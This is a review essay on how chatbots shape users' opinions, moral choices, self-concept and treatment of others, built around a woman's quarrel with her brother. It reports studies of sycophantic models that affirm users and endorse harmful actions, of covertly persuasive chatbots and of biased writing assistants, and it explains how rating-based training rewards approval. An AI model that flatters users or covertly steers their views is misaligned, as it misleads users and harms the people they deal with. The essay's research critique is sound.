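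The data also don't fully support the claim that participants were unaware of the influence. Teng and colleagues infer this because people liked the two chatbots about equally and found them about equally convincing. But people can like a salesman even when they notice that he wants to sell them something. It is also unclear what it means to find small talk about cats and dogs convincing.

Finally, the paper suggests that influence from AI may last longer than influence from people, because earlier research found that conformity to other people's opinions fades within about three days. But the Hong Kong experiment had no human persuader, so a five-minute discussion with a person might have had the same effect.

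### Deferring without weighing the reasons

If a chatbot changes people's minds by giving them good reasons, its influence may be no more troubling than that of a good book. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) investigated whether people are persuaded by the reasons or defer, which means adopting a view because the adviser holds it.

The studies used everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer who would pay $300. In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice that recommended either the selfish or the altruistic option. An AI model had written all of the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a man with a doctorate in philosophy. People who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers, and the supposed author made no detectable difference to the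 answers. Participants nevertheless rated the philosopher as more reliable.

The second study, with 490 people, tested whether an adviser's record affects its influence. Participants first asked an experimental chatbot for help with other problems. It gave half of them sensible answers and the other half absurd ones. For example, it advised one person who asked about lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People who got absurd answers thought much less of the chatbot. Both groups then got the same advice about a dilemma they had already judged. Selfish and altruistic advice pulled people's judgements about 24 points apart on a 100-point scale after sensible answers and about 29 points apart after absurd ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

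In the third study, with 663 people, the chatbot always recommended the selfish option but gave good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous ones. The version without reasons added only a dull restatement of the dilemma, yet it was as persuasive as the version with good reasons. Together, these two groups moved about 8 points towards selfishness. This suggests that people were not simply ignoring the adviser and considering the arguments, although the earlier results would fit that explanation. The ridiculous version, which warned that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this backfire and advise caution about it.

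Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and defer if nothing is obviously wrong with it. The main doubt is whether participants who were given no reasons really had none. An extra $100 is an obvious reason to sell the laptop to someone else, and participants could easily think of it themselves, so the written reasons may have added little. A dilemma in which the best argument is hard to think of would be a stronger test. Still, Landes and colleagues report that another group, working independently with a life-and-death dilemma, also found a bare recommendation as persuasive as one with a justification.

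Low trust does not seem to protect people much, in Britain or elsewhere. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), which covers 6,896 people in 12 countries, found that people generally trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones, but still tended to adjust their judgements towards the AI's advice. So the woman's chatbot might influence her even if she says she doesn't trust it with family matters, or doesn't find its arguments good. Landes and colleagues measured this influence only straight after the advice, so how long it lasts is unknown.

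### Writing with a machine and arguing with one

A machine can also change opinions without giving advice. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) report two preregistered experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The 2,582 participants wrote about public issues, including the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, while an AI assistant suggested ways to continue their sentences that were designed to favour one side. Afterwards, the participants' stated attitudes were closer to that side, by about half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions*. The shift occurred even among people who did not accept the suggested text, and warnings about bias did not meaningfully reduce it.

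Autocomplete does not clearly fit any of the three routes. It presents no opinion as its own, so people have no one to defer to or disagree with, and it does not praise what they have written. Perhaps its suggestions bring one side's considerations to mind while people are working out what they think.

Open argument seems to work less well. Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2026), recruited 266 Americans and gave each a controversial topic from a list of 50. Some debated it for at least ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to take the opposite side. Others debated a chatbot that also knew their background and opinions. A control group read a statement of the opposing view and could search the web.

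On a five-point scale, people's positions changed by an average of 0.75 points in the control group, 0.87 with the standard chatbot and 0.93 with the personalised one. Neither chatbot differed significantly from the control. These averages count movement in either direction, so they include people who moved further from the opposing view as well as those who moved towards it. Ten minutes of debate with a chatbot added little to reading a page, but the control group also read an opposing argument, so the experiment cannot show that people are unmoved by such arguments.

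The chatbot changed its position much more than the people did. It ended an average of 1.2 points from where it began in the standard version and 1.5 points in the personalised one, usually in the user's direction. Despite explicit instructions to disagree, it had moved most of the way to neutral after a few minutes of conversation.

These results conflict less with the Hong Kong experiment than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues asked about controversies on which people often have settled opinions, and their chatbot openly opposed participants. Teng and colleagues used short scenarios that most people had never considered, and their chatbot asked friendly questions and hid its aim. People plausibly change their minds more easily about a minor case that is new to them than about a public issue they have argued about for years. The woman's quarrel is probably somewhere in between, because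 it is new each evening but concerns someone she has known all her life.

### Approval

The chatbot's concessions in the debates are an example of sycophancy, which means affirming users whether or not this is warranted. Researchers first studied sycophancy mainly as agreement with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examine a broader kind in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They call it social sycophancy, and it occurs when a model affirms the user as a person. A model can do this even while contradicting what the user says. For example, a chatbot that answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you" disagrees with the statement but affirms the person.

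The researchers tested 11 language models on three collections of text. The first contained 3,027 general requests for advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where other users had decided that the poster was in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

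On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated. The models sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit cases and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. The technology site The Decoder describes a case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

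The Reddit users blamed the person telling the story even though they, like the models, had been given only that person's side, so the one-sided account doesn't justify the models' responses.

The rates for general advice and harmful actions count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, this was about 900 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,400 of the 6,560 harmful statements. The other replies were neutral or helped the user without commenting on the action. Models therefore endorsed nearly half of the harmful plans on which they took a clear position, not nearly half of all the harmful plans people mentioned to them. The Reddit figure avoids this problem because the researchers made the models choose between two verdicts.

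Three preregistered experiments, with 2,405 participants in total, tested how receiving approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. They then rated how far they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower these seven-point ratings were after approval than after disapproval.

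| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply supposedly from an AI or a person | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, as one would expect, since people know far more about their own quarrels than about a stranger's four-paragraph account. They were still substantial for a single conversation. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

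A warm style made no difference to how people judged the conflict. Whether they thought the reply came from an AI or a human made no difference either, although they trusted the supposed human more. Landes and colleagues found the same gap between trust and influence. Approval had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, and many described the approving chatbot as fair or honest. In Lee's earlier experiment, people grew suspicious of a computer that flattered them. Perhaps Cheng and colleagues found the opposite because agreement with one's own account of a quarrel doesn't feel like flattery.

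Part of the explanation may be that the approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. If the woman's chatbot kept the conversation on her own feelings and reasons, it could therefore affect how she treats her brother without saying anything false about him.

The biggest weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. In the live conversations, one chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The groups may have differed because approval made people surer of themselves, because criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues say that they struggled to create a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval. That finding is useful, but they could have added a group that thought about the conflict without a chatbot.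 Some participants in the live experiment may also have been in the right, in which case the critical chatbot was the one that misled them.

All three experiments measured people's intentions right after one exchange. An experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues followed people's use of sycophantic AI for three weeks, which is closer to the woman's situation.

### How training on ratings produces approval

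Nobody has to want a sycophantic chatbot in order to build one. Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. In one standard method, raters see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts these choices. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

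1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The developers then adjust the chatbot to produce higher-scoring replies, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot, because it repeatedly rewards the higher-scoring reply. Suppose that two replies are equally useful, but one expresses approval of the user and raters choose it 55% of the time. The formula then implies that the approving reply scores about 0.2 higher. In the ideal result of training, the odds of the chatbot giving that reply rise by a factor of e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 7.4, and a chatbot that at first gave each reply half the time now gives the approving one about 88% of the time.

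The experiments on approval suggest that users prefer it. Participants rated approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones, trusted the approving chatbot more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. This gives companies a commercial reason not to reduce sycophancy, in addition to the technical reason that it scores well.

Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, so their evidence about the cause is indirect. More direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model too sycophantic. The company later said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signals that kept sycophancy in check.

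The ratings also come from only one of the people the advice affects. If the woman gives a thumbs-up to a reply that blames her brother, the company records a satisfied user, but her brother never sees the reply and so can't rate it.

Sycophancy is not inevitable on this account, because developers can ask raters to mark down empty approval or train on other signals as well. The 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since replaced many of them. Anthropic found more recently that Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of conversations about relationships. That figure cannot be compared with the 51% for the Reddit posts, because the 51% covers only cases in which other people had already decided that the user was wrong.

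### Machines told to persuade and machines in ordinary use

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose which side the machine took. Teng and colleagues told their chatbot to shift ratings, Williams-Ceci and colleagues biased the writing assistant, and Landes and colleagues requested advice for each side of a dilemma. The results are a good guide to what a company, government or political campaign could do with a chatbot that people already use, but less so to what happens when nobody has given the chatbot such an aim.

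The experiments on approval come closest to ordinary chatbot use. For the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues used approving replies that GPT-4o had given without being told to approve, though they chose disputes in which it had sided with the user. In the live conversations, they told the chatbot to approve, but checked that it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. The approval in these experiments was therefore realistic, although the constant disapproval in the other condition was not.

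The influence also differs in direction, because the Hong Kong chatbot pushed people away from their first opinion, while a chatbot in ordinary use is more likely to strengthen it. Jiang and colleagues' debates suggest that this tendency to agree is strong, since their chatbots drifted towards the user's side despite instructions to argue the other. The most likely effect on someone like the woman is therefore that she keeps her first reaction to a quarrel, when a friend might have talked her out of it, and apologises less often. She is less likely to take on a machine's foreign values.

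Ordinary chatbots also have leanings that may be unintended. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports on a study in which models including ChatGPT, Claude and Llama consistently favoured doing nothing over acting in moral dilemmas. They also tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the researchers reworded a question so that the same choice required the opposite answer. Such a model might answer "no" when the woman asks whether she should ring her brother, and "no" again when she asks whether she should wait for him to ring. If she defers to bare recommendations as readily as the participants in Britain did, how she words the question could determine whether she rings him.

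## How talking with a machine affects personality and self-description

A woman who asks her chatbot whether to ring her brother might also tell it that she has always been the patient one, or that she can't bear people being late. Conversations like this can change how people describe themselves, even without any attempt to change them. Psychologists have studied this effect mainly in conversations between humans and have only begun to test whether it happens with machines.

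### Why conversation changes how people describe themselves

The simplest cause of changes in self-description is feedback. *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge* (Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir, 2021) reviews an experiment in which a conversation partner described people as dominant or submissive. Those who had no chance to dispute the description later rated themselves in line with it. In another experiment, people who answered leading questions that implied they were extraverted, or introverted, later rated themselves accordingly. To answer, they probably recalled examples that fitted the question, and still had those in mind when they rated themselves. Telling someone about one's life may have a similar effect, because it brings back some memories and leaves out others.

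Trying to understand another person can also change how people see themselves. To guess how a friend feels after a rejection, people often recall a rejection of their own. Meyer, Zhao and Tamir (*Simulating Other People Changes the Self*, 2019) proposed that what people know about the friend can then get mixed into what they know about themselves, much as misleading information can alter a witness's memory of a crime. In the first of their eight studies, 185 people rated how good or bad they had felt during 42 events in their own lives, such as receiving good news. They then imagined how a friend similar to them would feel during some of these events and how the average American would feel during others, and rated their own memories again.

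Across the eight studies, people's memories and trait ratings moved towards those of the person they had imagined, and the change was still there 24 hours later. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues later found that changed memories lasted at least 48 hours, and that a change in one trait spread to traits with similar meanings.

Imagining a chatbot may change people less than imagining another person. Schneider, Rubin-McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Requires Activation of Self-Knowledge to Change Self-Concept*, found that imagining someone else changes people more when they draw more on what they know about themselves to do it. People draw on this knowledge less when imagining someone unlike them, and a chatbot lacks experiences they have had, such as being rejected.

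When two people talk, each seems to influence how the other describes themselves. In *Self-views converge during enjoyable conversations* (Welker, Wheatley and colleagues, 2024), people in groups of four talked with each of the others in turn. Partners described themselves more similarly after talking than before, and the pairs who converged most also enjoyed their conversations most.

### An experiment with GPT-4o

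*AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) adapted this experiment to a chatbot. Its 92 American participants rated how well 20 traits described them, from 0 to 100. Twelve traits were positive, such as "cheerful" and "loyal", and eight were negative, such as "jealous" and "cranky". Each participant then talked with GPT-4o and rated the same traits again.

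The researchers randomly assigned 46 people to discuss personal topics, such as their most treasured memory, and 46 to discuss non-personal ones, such as gardening tips or why cats are so popular on the internet. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

To measure GPT-4o's traits, Li and colleagues had it complete the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged the answers. The averages ranged from 65 to 87 for positive traits and from 9 to 17 for negative ones. Whether a language model has a personality in any deeper sense is disputed, but the experiment only requires that its style give users the impression of one.

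The researchers measured how far a participant was from the machine by adding up the differences on all 20 traits, ignoring whether each was positive or negative:

D(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁| + |x₂ − y₂| + … + |x₂₀ − y₂₀|

Alignment is the distance before the conversation minus the distance after it. Here is an example with three traits and invented numbers:

| | Cheerful | Organised | Jealous | Distance from the machine |
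|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 80 | 70 | 10 | |
| User before | 50 | 60 | 40 | 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 |
| User after | 56 | 62 | 35 | 24 + 8 + 25 = 57 |

The alignment is 70 − 57 = 13, or a little over 4 points per trait. The real participants moved less. Their average distances, out of a possible 2,000 points, were:

| Topics | Before | After | Change per trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 419 | 383 | 1.8 points closer |
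| Non-personal | 455 | 438 | 0.8 points closer (not statistically significant) |

The change in the personal group was statistically significant but small (d = 0.22). For comparison, participants' ratings moved up or down by an average of 7.8 points per trait between the two questionnaires, and most of that movement did not bring them closer to the machine.

People who had longer conversations tended to align more, although the correlation was weak (r = 0.25). In the personal group, 33 of the 46 participants said they noticed no change in how they saw themselves.

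Participants in the personal group also became more alike, as one would expect if they all moved towards the same profile. The average distance between two of them fell by about 5%. The published significance test overstates the evidence for this, because it treated all 1,035 possible pairs as independent observations even though each person belonged to 45 of them.

Participants who aligned more with the machine enjoyed the conversation more. Li and colleagues suggest that alignment helped people perceive the machine's traits accurately, and that this made the conversation more enjoyable by strengthening their sense of sharing its thoughts and feelings. But they measured all of this after the conversation, so the enjoyment may have come first. Someone who has just had a pleasant chat is likely to rate it highly and to feel less cranky.

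### Other explanations for the change

People who answer the same questionnaire twice can appear to converge without talking to anyone. Izuma and Kakinuma (2025) raised this objection to the original experiment with human partners in *Not only self-views but also any ratings converge without conversations*. Ratings contain some random error, and people tend to answer more consistently when they repeat a questionnaire soon after. On Li and colleagues' measure, more consistent answers will on average be closer to any fixed profile, including a machine's. Izuma and Kakinuma had people rate themselves on 60 traits several times, with arithmetic problems in between and instructions not to communicate with anyone, and their self-ratings still converged.

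In *Reply to Izuma and Kakinuma*, Welker, Wheatley and Meyer (2025) added a control group of 64 people who rated themselves twice, at least a day apart, with no conversation in between. This group converged too, but people who had talked with someone converged more (d = 0.28 after the first conversation). The researchers recruited the control group after the original experiment, so they could not assign people to the two conditions at random. Still, human conversation probably has some effect of its own.

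Li and colleagues had no group without a conversation, but their comparison between topics partly makes up for this. Both groups completed the questionnaire twice, so if repetition made everyone equally consistent, it cannot explain why the personal group moved further (p = 0.026 for the difference). Greater consistency could still explain part of the result if thinking about oneself makes self-ratings more consistent than thinking about gardening does.

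The comparison also can't show that the chatbot made people describe themselves as more cheerful and less cranky. The personal topics included their proudest accomplishments and what they were most grateful for, and writing about these in a diary for nine minutes might have the same effect. To find out, the researchers would have needed a group that wrote about the personal topics without a chatbot.

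A related problem is that GPT-4o's profile is close to what most people would like to be. Participants' average ratings moved towards the machine on 16 of the 20 traits, but on 14 of those 16 this was also the flattering direction. The two explanations make different predictions only where participants began with a clearly higher average than GPT-4o on a positive trait. There were four such traits:

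| Trait | GPT-4o | Participants before | Participants after | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 | Away from the machine |
| Organised | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 | Away from the machine |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 | Towards the machine |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 | Towards the machine |

These averages combine both topic groups, and the changes are too small to favour either explanation. A better test would give the chatbot different personalities and see whether people who talk with a gloomy or reserved one come to describe themselves as gloomier or more reserved. Li and colleagues recommend such experiments.

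GPT-4o may also have changed people's ratings by praising them. The researchers found that only 13 of the 1,919 turns of conversation explicitly mentioned a trait from the questionnaire, so GPT-4o is unlikely to have changed the ratings by telling people they were generous or loyal. But a chatbot can praise someone without naming a trait, for example by calling an accomplishment impressive.

The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that people describe themselves slightly more favourably after a short personal conversation with a friendly chatbot, and much weaker evidence that they take on its personality. It covered a single session and relied entirely on self-ratings. Li and colleagues describe the changes as short-term shifts, and they did not check whether participants who called themselves less hot-tempered went on to lose their tempers less often.

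### How AI use might change personality

Mayer (2025), in *How Human Personality Will Change With the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, considers longer-term changes. Mayer uses "personality" broadly, to include motives, emotional responses and mental skills as well as traits and self-concept. The account draws on research into earlier technologies, and it describes several ways in which using AI could change people:

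- **Coaching.** Some people use AI as a coach to guide them.
- **Companionship.** Others rely on AI for company, and may have fewer experiences with other people as a result.
- **Use and disuse of skills.** People who rely on AI at work may produce better results while their own cognitive skills decline.
- **Self-concept.** People may come to see themselves differently, especially as they present more of themselves online, where humans and bots are becoming hard to tell apart.

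Not all of these require the machine to be a social actor. Using a pocket calculator can make someone's mental arithmetic worse. If the woman stopped seeing her friends because she preferred the chatbot, she might change mainly because she missed their company, whatever the chatbot was like. So even a lasting change in a user's personality would not show that the machine had influenced her as a friend would.

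Mayer's account is theoretical, so it is best read as a list of hypotheses. Mayer suggests that psychologists should classify the ways people use AI and relate them to measures of personality. That would be a useful start, but it would have the same problem as research on friends, because people choose how they use AI just as they choose their friends. If people who use chatbots for company turned out to be more withdrawn, they might have been that way before they started.

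### Coaching people who want to change

Coaching is the easiest of Mayer's routes to test, because researchers can randomly decide who gets a coach and when. Research on clinical treatment also gives good reason to think coaching could work. *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 207 studies of such treatment that found marked changes in personality, mainly a fall in neuroticism, with most of the change in the first few weeks.

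Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention*, tested a smartphone app called PEACH with 1,523 people. Participants chose a trait to increase or decrease. According to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, a later paper on the app, about three quarters wanted to have fewer negative emotions, be more conscientious or be more extraverted. Participants exchanged messages twice a day for three months with a chatbot that gave them information, encouragement, feedback and small tasks to practise new behaviour.

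Stieger and colleagues also asked friends, relatives and partners to rate the participants, which makes this better evidence about traits than self-ratings alone. The changes were:

| Participant's goal | Change in own ratings | Change in other people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Increase a trait | d = 0.52 | d = 0.35 |
| Decrease a trait | d = −0.58 | d = −0.22 (not statistically significant) |

The changes were still present three months after the coaching ended. An effect of 0.5 is about ten times the effect Shan and Zölitz found from having conscientious groupmates, although their students were not trying to become more conscientious.

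The trial probably exaggerates what the app would do for most people. Only 552 of the 1,523 participants completed the questionnaire at three months, and those who felt they were making no progress may have been more likely to drop out. The control group also waited only one month before starting the programme, so the trial has no measure of how much people would have changed without coaching over the full three months or by the follow-up.

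Olaru and colleagues reanalysed the data from these 552 people, comparing those working on a particular trait with those working on a different one. This comparison is stricter because everyone in it had used the app and wanted to change something. Participants who wanted to be more extraverted reported becoming much more sociable, but did not report changes in other aspects of extraversion. Those who wanted to be more conscientious reported becoming moderately more productive and organised, but not more conscientious in other respects.

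In this analysis, other people's ratings changed only slightly, and the changes were not statistically significant. The groups were fairly small, so this result does not rule out a real change, but it leaves the evidence from observers mixed. Olaru and colleagues also note that self-reflection could change how people interpret the questions. For example, someone who has spent three months practising being organised may have a new idea of what "organised" means.

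*Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* reports a later trial of an app designed only to increase conscientiousness. The 44 people who remained after 12 weeks either had multiple sclerosis or were healthy older adults. Self-rated conscientiousness rose among those who used the app (d = 0.93) but did not change among those on a waiting list. The programme also included scheduled sessions with a human coach, so the increase can't be attributed to the app alone, and the trial was small enough that the size of the effect is only a rough estimate.

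These trials provide the best evidence so far that a machine can help to change a personality trait, probably through reminders and practice rather than by example. However, the participants had chosen a programme that set them tasks to do away from the screen, and the PEACH trial took place before chatbots built on large language models were widely used. The trials provide little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for other reasons, such as the woman who wants advice about her brother and has never asked for help in becoming more patient. Her brother might also be better able than she is to judge whether she had become more patient.

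### Machines that adapt to their users

A user and a chatbot can also become more alike because the chatbot changes. In *Chameleon LLMs*, Xing, Niu and Srivastava (2025) measured the personality of several language models before and after long conversations with simulated users. The models' apparent agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness shifted readily in response to the user's personality, while emotional stability and intellect changed less. Simulated users may behave differently from real ones, but Jiang and colleagues' chatbots similarly drifted towards the opinions of the people they were debating.

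Li and colleagues did not measure GPT-4o's traits again after each conversation, so they would have missed any change in them. Such a change would matter for the long-term effect on users. A chatbot with a fixed personality might gradually make its users more alike, while one that adapted to each user would be more likely to confirm how they already saw themselves. After a year with an adaptive chatbot, the woman might be surer than ever that she was the patient one in the family, partly because the chatbot had picked up her way of talking about it.

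Sharing a user's opinions may matter more than sharing their personality. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), researchers gave an AI assistant particular traits and opinions. Matching users' opinions affected their responses much more than matching their personalities. A company that wanted to keep users satisfied would therefore gain more from a chatbot that agreed with them than from one with a similar personality.

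## How habits formed with machines carry over to other people

A chatbot that always agrees with its user also requires little in return. A woman who talks to one in the evenings can skip the greeting, ignore its questions and come back the next day without apologising, and its replies will be as patient as before. Her brother would mind being treated this way, but after a year she might start to treat him as she treats the chatbot.

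### Norm leakage and spillover

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, call this possibility norm leakage. They mean that communication habits people form with AI carry over into how they talk to and judge one another. They propose that it happens in four steps:

1. Users find that terse commands work about as well as polite requests.
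2. The chatbot never takes offence, so users don't have to justify themselves or make amends.
3. With repetition, the efficient style becomes a habit.
4. The habit appears in conversations with people, who expect more courtesy.

Sycophancy would strengthen the habit, because a chatbot that approves of whatever a curt user wants gives that user even less reason to change.

In norm leakage, people carry habits formed with machines over to other people, the reverse of the "computers are social actors" thesis. It is a form of spillover, the effect of behaviour learned in one setting on behaviour in another. For example, people who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home. Gu and colleagues mention two common explanations. One is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they act inconsistently. The other is self-perception, in which people work out what they are like partly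 from what they do, so someone who gives curt orders all day may conclude that she is a direct person.

Both explanations depend on how similar the two settings seem. The woman won't feel inconsistent being curt with a chatbot and polite to her brother if she thinks of them as entirely different. Habits also tend to depend on cues, and a chatbot's window on her phone looks much like the one she uses to text her brother. If the theory is right, her text messages should change before her conversation at dinner does. Gu and colleagues expect more spillover as chatbots come to resemble human partners, but accept that the remaining differences may limit it. If people learn separate scripts for machines, as Gambino, Fox and Ratan proposed, they may use those scripts only with machines.

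There is some evidence for the first step, that people talk to machines differently. According to *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, people may write shorter messages to chatbots than to other people, and swear more in them. Schneier on Security's *Don’t Talk to People Like They’re Chatbots* (2024) predicted that people would learn to speak with "the cold precision of a programmer", partly because anecdotes and colourful sayings often confused language models. Current models handle both well, so convenience is now the main reason to be terse.

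### Harsher judgements after working with an AI

The experiments closest to this account are in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024). In two preregistered studies with 1,261 recruits, each person spent two and a half minutes with a partner thinking up a funny caption for a photo. The researchers told half of them that the partner was an AI and the other half that it was another participant, called Alex. Everyone actually worked with GPT-4, which had slightly different instructions as Alex so that it would sound human. Participants then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", supposedly written by someone else called Taylor, from 1 to 10.

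People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings (d = 0.24). A randomly chosen person from this group would be a harsher judge than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 57% of the time. The second study found the same effect when participants expected Taylor to see the rating (d = 0.24) and nearly the same effect when only the researchers would see it (d = 0.21). The private ratings suggest that people thought less of the caption and had not just become less tactful. These figures come from the 526 of 761 participants who passed a comprehension check, but the results were similar with everyone included.

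The transcripts only partly fit norm leakage. Participants were more demanding and less warm towards the AI than towards Alex, and they left more of the work to it. However, they were not significantly less polite, and courtesy is one of the main things Gu and colleagues expect people to drop.

Tey and colleagues also checked whether the AI group had seen better captions, which would have made Taylor's look worse. A separate sample of 946 people found the two groups' captions equally funny.

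Two and a half minutes is too short to form a habit. Participants more likely stayed in the frame of mind they had adopted with the AI, treating a caption as a product to assess, with nobody's feelings involved. It is also unclear which group changed, because nobody worked alone. Joking with Alex may have made people more generous, in which case the AI did no harm but lacked that benefit. The difference would still matter for someone who talks to a chatbot instead of a friend, but much less for someone who would otherwise be alone.

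### Cooperation after playing with a bot

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, ran two preregistered studies of how people behave when money is at stake. The 4,171 American participants played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns most by defecting while the other cooperates.

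Participants played ten rounds with a partner that the researchers described as either a bot or a human. The partner was always a simple program that followed one of four strategies: cooperating every time, defecting every time, choosing at random, or playing tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the participant's previous move. Participants then played ten more rounds with a new partner, and the researchers told them, truthfully, that this one was human.

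The table shows how the first partner affected cooperation with the second, in odds ratios. A value below 1 means less cooperation. With an odds ratio of 0.74, someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time would cooperate about 53% of the time.

| First partner | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed bot, compared with supposed human | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Tit for tat, compared with random | 3.11 | 1.93 |
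| Always cooperated, compared with random | 1.86 | 1.60 |
| Always defected, compared with random | No difference at first, lower from round 3 | No difference at first, lower from round 4 |

People cooperated less with a human after playing with a bot, however the bot had behaved. In Study 1, suspicion may explain some of this, because people who had played with a bot were more likely to doubt that their next partner was human. Study 1 also paired people who had just had the same experience, so two people who had each played with a selfish partner could have made each other less cooperative. Study 2 paired people regardless of their earlier experience. In that study, people who had played with a bot and people who had played with a human were equally suspicious, and the effect was smaller but still present.

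Harrell and Traeger think that people feel less empathy for a bot and that this lower empathy persists. In Study 2, participants reported less empathy for a bot before play began, but allowing for this only moved the odds ratio from 0.74 to 0.82, so lower empathy explains at most part of the effect. They also suggest that people who had played with a bot may have had to adjust to a different kind of partner, while the rest went from one supposed human to another.

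The first partner's strategy affected how people played the next game about as strongly when that partner was a bot as when it was a supposed human. This is also the best evidence that machines can improve how people treat one another. Judging by the figures from Study 2, people who had played with a tit-for-tat bot began the next game more cooperatively than people who had played with a supposed human choosing at random. They may simply have learned that cooperating was to their advantage. The benefit had disappeared by the fifth round with the new partner, whereas the harm from a partner who always defected appeared later and lasted to the end of the game.

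These bots were shown as pictures of a robot, and they could make moves but not talk. Communication usually helps people cooperate, so a chatbot might do less damage. Still, people also seem to treat language models less generously than humans. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* reports that people playing this game made somewhat lower offers to a language model than to a human.

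The effect may also depend on culture. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States and found that the Japanese cooperated with AI as much as with humans, while the Americans cooperated less with AI than with humans. If people treat others worse because they have just practised treating a machine worse, the effect should be weaker in Japan.

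### Unfair machines and humanlike machines

How a machine treats people could also affect how they treat others. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments in which an AI or a human gave participants an unfair share of money or tasks. Participants then played a second game, where they could give up some of their own reward to punish a different player, a human who had behaved selfishly. The table shows how many chose to punish.

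| Experiment | People | After an unfair AI | After an unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 12% | 19% |
| 2a, a year before ChatGPT's release | 401 | 78% | 88% |
| 2b, a year after ChatGPT's release | 521 | 74% | 84% |
| 3, unfair division of tasks, real rewards | 1,004 | 64% | 77% |

Punishment was much more common in the later experiments, after the researchers added a fair player to the second game. But the gap between AI and human was in the same direction every time, and ChatGPT's arrival made little difference to it. Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed the AI less than they blamed a human for the same unfairness, so they had less desire to see anyone punished. A habit of giving curt orders can't explain this, since the participants had given none. It is also unclear whether an unfair AI made people indifferent, as the paper's title suggests, or an unfair human made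 them angrier than usual.

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, start from the opposite concern, that people see too much humanity in machines. When a machine seems to have feelings, people place it closer to the category of humans. They then judge humans in general partly by this example, a process psychologists call assimilation. Because the machine still seems less human than a person does, their view of humans falls.

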